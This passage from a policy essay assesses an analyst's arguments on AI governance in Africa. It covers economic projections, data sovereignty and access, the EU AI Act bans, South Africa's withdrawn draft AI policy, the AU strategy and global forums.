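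Later estimates for Africa alone vary widely. The African Development Bank's *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025) projects up to $1 trillion in extra GDP by 2035. The bank's underlying study, *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025), projects an economy of $4.23 trillion in 2035 on the current path and $5.23 trillion with AI, a difference of about 24%. That gain requires digital infrastructure, skilled workers, usable data and plenty of capital, and Allen says much of this is missing. PwC's newer research, as reported by IT-Online, estimates a boost of up to 4.9 percentage points over a decade, or roughly $180 billion on an economy of today's size. McKinsey's *Africa's gen AI potential* estimates $61 billion to $103 billion, but only for generative AI.

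One source supports a gain of about a trillion dollars, though over a longer period and assuming favourable conditions. Most of the other figures are a fifth of that or less.

### Keeping data at home

Allen wants African states to control data about their own people and institutions (data sovereignty). She also wants researchers, regulators and local developers to be able to obtain data, especially from the platforms (data access). She treats these almost as one demand, but a government could achieve either without the other, and they sometimes conflict.

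Allen uses Rwanda as her example of sovereignty. She writes that its "Vision 2025 strategy" designated much of its open data, including public, financial and social security records, as a national asset. The reference is hard to trace because Rwanda's long-term national plans are called Vision 2020 and Vision 2050. The description is also confusing, because governments publish open data for anyone to use, and nobody should publish a citizen's social security record.

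Allen says that Rwanda has taken steps to "ensure data sovereignty" but still needs the means to store the data locally. Calling data an asset doesn't give a state control of it, and storing it locally wouldn't be enough either. If a foreign company runs the data centre, it may hold the encryption keys and decide who can log in. The company's home government may also have power over it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order American companies to hand over data even when the servers are abroad. A state with good contracts, its own keys and competent engineers may have more control over data stored in Europe than a state without them has over data stored in its own capital.

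Storing data locally makes it harder for a foreign government or supplier to cut a country off from its own records, and it lets local courts send inspectors to the place where the data is held. But it also helps a government that wants to spy on its citizens. Allen's standard is human security, which includes safety from the state, and she writes that clarity about what governments collect is a check on "executive overreach". By that standard Rwanda is an odd model, given the network of accounts that flooded X with praise for its president, and Allen doesn't discuss who would protect Rwandans' records from their own government.

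Africa has very little capacity to store data. The Stimson Center (2026) reported in April that the continent had 2% of the world's data centres. The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025) reported the previous September that it had less than 1% of global capacity. These figures can both be right if the average African centre has less than half the capacity of the average centre worldwide.

Building more data centres is risky because they need steady electricity, imported hardware and enough paying customers. iAfrica lists unreliable power and a shortage of computing hardware among the region's main constraints. A government that builds first may end up with an expensive, underused data centre with ageing chips. Mandon advises poorer countries to "start with governance, not infrastructure", since a small AI office and a privacy law cost far less. That advice relies partly on the shaky reading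 of the IMF's legal scores, but the point about cost is sound.

A modest facility can store a small country's public records, but training a large AI model takes enormous computing power. Allen mentions only storage for Rwanda, which is more realistic but would do little to reduce the dependence on foreign models that she complains about.

Sharing facilities would spread the cost. In African Business' *Data is the new oil* (2025), Lacina Koné, who heads the intergovernmental alliance Smart Africa, argues that African data must stay in Africa, a looser demand than keeping each country's data within its own borders. Smart Africa has since set up an AI council whose tasks include computing power. The African Union's 2022 Data Policy Framework also favours a continental approach. Digital Watch's *African Union (AU) Data Policy Framework* describes its aim as the free and secure flow of data across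 the continent. If every state kept its data within its borders, developers would struggle to collect enough text in languages spoken in several countries, such as Swahili or Hausa.

### Opening platform data

Allen supports the second demand with a decision by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the African Union's human rights body. She reports Berger's account of an "African Alliance for Access to Data resolution" that would allow more scrutiny of how social media platforms work. The name is wrong, because the Alliance is an organisation. Research ICT Africa's *Advancing the development of Data Access Guidelines through Resolution 620* (2025) lists the Alliance and UNESCO among the partners of a later workshop.

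The *Resolution on Promoting and Harnessing Data Access* (2024) of the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights is both broader and weaker than Allen's description. It doesn't mention social media, though the Commission expresses concern about data exploitation by "big tech entities". The Commission urges states to make data held by public institutions and publicly funded bodies public by default, and to do the same for data held by private companies only where there is "an overriding public interest in access". States may make exceptions that human rights standards justify, which should protect personal records.

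Platform data could fall under the clause on private companies, but someone would first have to show the overriding public interest. Arends (2024), in *Give us our data back, says AU*, leaves out that condition and reads the resolution as a step towards giving African users the access to their own data that Europeans already have. That access would be welcome, but it wouldn't help Allen much. A researcher studying an election campaign needs data on thousands of accounts, including how many people saw each post and which accounts acted together, and a user can't provide that by downloading their own TikTok history.

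Her two demands also conflict here. The Commission presumes that public data should be open, while a government that regards data as a national asset has a reason to ration or sell it. Moving servers to Kigali or Johannesburg wouldn't give researchers access to the data either. For Allen's work on disinformation, access is the much more useful demand, because it would let researchers measure the reach of the campaigns she describes.

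Progress has been slow. The resolution creates no right that researchers could use against a platform. It instructs the Commission's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, Ourveena Geereesha Topsy-Sonoo, to consult and develop standards. Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, held a workshop on the standards in Johannesburg in September 2025, and Media Rights Agenda's *African Commission Calls for Public Input into Draft Instrument* reports that the Commission has asked governments and civil society to comment on draft guidelines. Topsy-Sonoo's *Intersession Report* (2026), for the Commission's session of April and May 2026, covered their development. Development Diaries reports in *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions* that the Commission adopted three more resolutions around the same time, on platform accountability, data rights and information integrity,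 and complains that most major newsrooms on the continent barely covered them.

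## Rules for AI: South Africa, the African Union and global forums

Allen has never set out a full plan for governing AI, but in her December 2024 article for the Institute for Security Studies she calls for South African rules that are "realistic and achievable" and protect human security. She also wants the government to talk to AI companies and messaging platforms about how people use their products, and to raise African concerns at forums such as the G20.

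In April 2025, also for the Institute for Security Studies, she recommended AI training for journalists and public campaigns that present professional journalism as a public good, neither of which requires a law. She doubted that South Africa's debate about regulating online content would lead to measures that catch people who use AI to impersonate reporters.

### The European Union's bans

In December 2024 Allen contrasted South Africa's inaction with the upcoming bans in the EU's AI Act, including those on predicting crime and on biometric identification in public places. Four months later she wrote that Africa "arguably should not" replicate the Act, because many people think the continent lacks the data and capacity and has unequal access to technology.

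She makes the bans sound broader than they are. Article 5 of the Act contains the eight that took effect on 2 February 2025:

| Banned use of AI | Limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if they materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Same test of distortion and harm |
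| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the original data |
| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality; AI may support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime |
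| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data is legal |
| Live remote biometric identification in public places by law enforcement | Police may search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locate suspects in listed serious crimes |

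Police can use live identification only if a national law allows it and a court or an independent authority gives permission. In an emergency, they can start without permission and apply for it within 24 hours. The ban doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

The bans are in force, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

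Allen's two uses of the Act are compatible, though she doesn't explain how. A country can ban a few dangerous practices without copying the Act's full system of audits, standards and regulators. Forbidding the police to scan crowds takes far fewer resources than checking every AI system that a bank or hospital buys. But the exceptions still need independent courts and officials willing to refuse police requests, so the difference is smaller than it looks. The bans would also do little about disinformation, the subject of most of her articles, since the Act deals with political deepfakes mainly by requiring labels.

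### South Africa's withdrawn policy

As of early December 2026, South Africa has no national AI policy and no draft open for comment. The framework that Allen discussed dates from August 2024 and attracted 32 submissions. On 10 April 2026 the government published a full draft, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), in the official Gazette and gave the public until 10 June to comment.

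The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, after 16 days, because the news outlet News24 had discovered that several of the academic journals it cited were fictitious. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". The Cabinet then approved a rework, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a notice in the Gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal official. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that AI had hallucinated up to six of the references. The department suspended two officials while it investigated.

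The law firm DLA Piper (2026) pointed out that the drafters hadn't applied the "vigilant human oversight" they recommended to others. The department and the Cabinet both missed the draft's invented references, which journalists later caught. This is an embarrassing example of the weakness Allen describes.

The new timetable has already slipped. In May the department aimed to publish a revised draft for comment in January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Schutters's *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026) reported that by September Malatsi was promising only to put the draft before the Cabinet by the end of the financial year in March. Public comment will follow, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). An independent panel of experts will review the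 new text but not write it, ITWeb reports.

In November, the officials rewriting South Africa's AI policy told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief MPs on the new version, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. On 1 December, Whitehead's *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (2026) still described the rewrite as a reset.

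In the meantime, South Africans have some protection under the Protection of Personal Information Act, which Allen mentions. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated profiling and have legal or similarly serious effects. Even if the Cabinet approves a policy in 2027, any new offences or powers will still need legislation, because a policy isn't a law.

### The April draft and Allen's demands

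The draft covered nearly everything Allen had asked for. To improve transparency, it would have required organisations to tell people in plain language when an automated decision affected them, and allowed people to challenge the decision. Public bodies would have had to report their use of AI and name an official responsible for it. To address bias, the department proposed frequent tests, compulsory assessments of the effects on gender and human rights, and investment in African data.

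Some other proposals could have made people less safe from the state. The department wanted an "Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre" to watch service delivery across government, and a system that would combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". Allen wants governments to be clear about what data they collect and why, which is especially important for a central system like this. One passage describes local personal data as a "public good", though elsewhere in the same document the department promised strict enforcement of privacy law.

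The proposals on oversight were also confused. The department wanted humans to control AI in critical systems, with "safety brakes", and said AI shouldn't replace human decisions in critical government functions. But it counted reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of oversight. In this method, people rate a model's answers during training, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers people prefer. This can improve the model's behaviour, but it doesn't provide human review of the model's later decisions, such as rejecting a grant application.

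The draft most clearly fails Allen's test of realism. It proposed seven new bodies, for which the money was still to be found: a national AI commission, an ethics board, a regulator, an ombudsperson, a safety institute, the monitoring centre and an insurance fund. The insurance fund would have compensated people harmed by AI when nobody could establish who was liable. The department modelled it on the Road Accident Fund, which has had severe financial problems for years.

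The schedule was also unrealistic, because the department planned to finish the policy and publish draft rules on "unacceptable risks" in the 2025/26 financial year, which had ended ten days before the draft appeared. The government had still not decided what to ban 16 months after Allen complained that South Africa had no bans.

The draft borrowed from Europe, including the AI Act's sorting of systems by risk. It also recommended applying parts of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess the risks they create and undergo independent audits. That law also gives approved researchers access to platform data. Such access would be more useful for Allen's work on disinformation than most of the AI Act, but the draft's summary of the Digital Services Act omits it.

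The next version may be simpler. Van Rooyen (2026), in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*, reported in July that the government would issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy. The April draft already left a lot to the sectors, so the change may be less radical than the title suggests. This approach should work well enough for banking, which has experienced regulators. It suits Allen's concerns less well, because disinformation and state surveillance don't belong to any one sector.

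### The Continental AI Strategy

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is the main attempt to coordinate AI policy among its 55 member states. The AU's Executive Council, which brings together ministers from those states, adopted it in Accra in July 2024. It has five focus areas:

- using AI's benefits for development, public services and business
- addressing its risks, including those to rights, safety, peace and reliable information
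- building infrastructure, skills, data and research
- cooperating within Africa and with other regions
- increasing public and private investment

The AU strategy isn't a treaty, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. Member states have the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for turning it into national policy. When the AU adopted it, only six of them had a separate AI strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

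The first phase of the timetable covers 2025 and 2026, when states and AU bodies are supposed to set up governance frameworks, write national strategies and find money. The AU will review progress in 2027 and start the main projects in 2028. South Africa, one of the continent's largest economies, will almost certainly end the first phase without a policy.

The section on security is broader than anything Allen has written on the subject. It covers cyberattacks, fraud, illegal surveillance, synthetic media that damages trust in government, autonomous weapons, and the use of generative AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. It also describes how a faulty prediction could start a conflict. If an AI system wrongly forecasts an attack, one side prepares for war, the other responds, and each takes the other's preparations as proof of the threat.

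The AU proposes an expert group on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety, an annual conference and stronger cyber defences. These are mostly ways of studying the problem. Allen's complaint about the shortage of local research seems right, since the AU concedes that it needs more research on AI's effects on African security and cites a British government paper in its list of generative AI threats.

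### Do African leaders take the risks seriously?

In April 2025 Allen cited the strategy as evidence that African leaders were embracing AI's benefits, but wrote that "a sense of urgency in understanding the risks appears lacking". The text only partly supports her, since risk is one of its five focus areas and the AU Commission has instructions to study short-, medium- and long-term dangers. But by a rough count, only four of the fifteen action areas mainly concern rules, ethics, safety or reliable information. Most of the others promote AI or build the capacity to use it.

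Allen also overlooks the AU's Peace and Security Council, which is responsible for preventing and managing conflicts. It held a meeting on AI in June 2024, before the AU had adopted the strategy, and another in March 2025, shortly before her article. The Council asked for further study and has pushed for a common African position. The AU had already agreed such a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. So African leaders were discussing the security risks, but neither these discussions nor a common position would have helped a newsroom identify a fake recording.

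In one count, 26.8% of the states measured showed concrete activity on AI safety. This may support Allen, but the figure could be low because governments don't care or because they lack staff and money. South Africa's record suggests the problem is at least partly competence. Malatsi said in May that he wanted to avoid a long policy vacuum, but the date for submitting a new draft to the Cabinet has since moved from November 2026 to March 2027.

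Allen was probably right that action lagged behind the risks, and her October 2026 phrase "regulatory lethargy" still fits South Africa. Her suggestion that leaders had little interest in understanding those risks was less convincing.

### Africa in global debates

Allen says that Africa is the site of "intense geopolitical competition" for its data and that outsiders largely see it as an untapped market. She wants guardrails so that this competition doesn't override the interests of African citizens. In December 2024 she hoped that South Africa would use its 2025 G20 presidency to continue the work of Brazil, whose AI priorities had included transparency, accountability and human oversight.

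South Africa put AI on the agenda and created a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The declaration from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 repeated familiar principles, including transparency and human oversight. The summit also backed an AI for Africa initiative, a voluntary effort to expand the continent's computing power, skills and data, but none of these measures imposed obligations on companies.

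The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, boycotted the summit. President Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in Florida. Allen couldn't have predicted this in 2024, but it shows how little a host can achieve when the most important country stays away. The AU has its own seat at the G20, so Africa as a whole remained represented.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, most African governments endorsed the non-binding Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Its best-known promise is a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, businesses, skills and research, drawn from public, private and philanthropic money. The declaration also covers governance and safety, but the prominence of the investment fund fits Allen's view of the continent's priorities.

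The United Nations has a wider membership than the G20. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Africa had some influence on its origins, because Zambia and Sweden led the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies. Countries can use the Dialogue to compare policies and discuss cooperation, but it can't make binding rules.

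A seat at meetings in Geneva doesn't guarantee much influence either. The African Union says that expensive travel, poor information about events and a shortage of officials who can follow the technical discussions make it hard to take part. It recommends training diplomats, agreeing common positions beforehand and bidding to host more events in Africa. These recommendations are more useful than Allen's general call to seize the opportunity of the G20.

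This diplomacy arguably matters less than competent institutions at home. A global principle of transparency helps a South African only if a local body can demand an explanation from the company or department that used the AI. Mandon similarly advises poorer countries to begin with a small AI office and a privacy law. South Africa had international attention when it hosted the G20 in November 2025, but it still withdrew its own AI policy five months later.

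The case is weaker where African governments deal with foreign companies. A regulator in Kigali or Pretoria can supervise its own police alone, but a platform based in California can easily ignore a request from one small market for data on an influence campaign. A joint request from AU members would be harder to refuse, provided that each had an office able to use the data.
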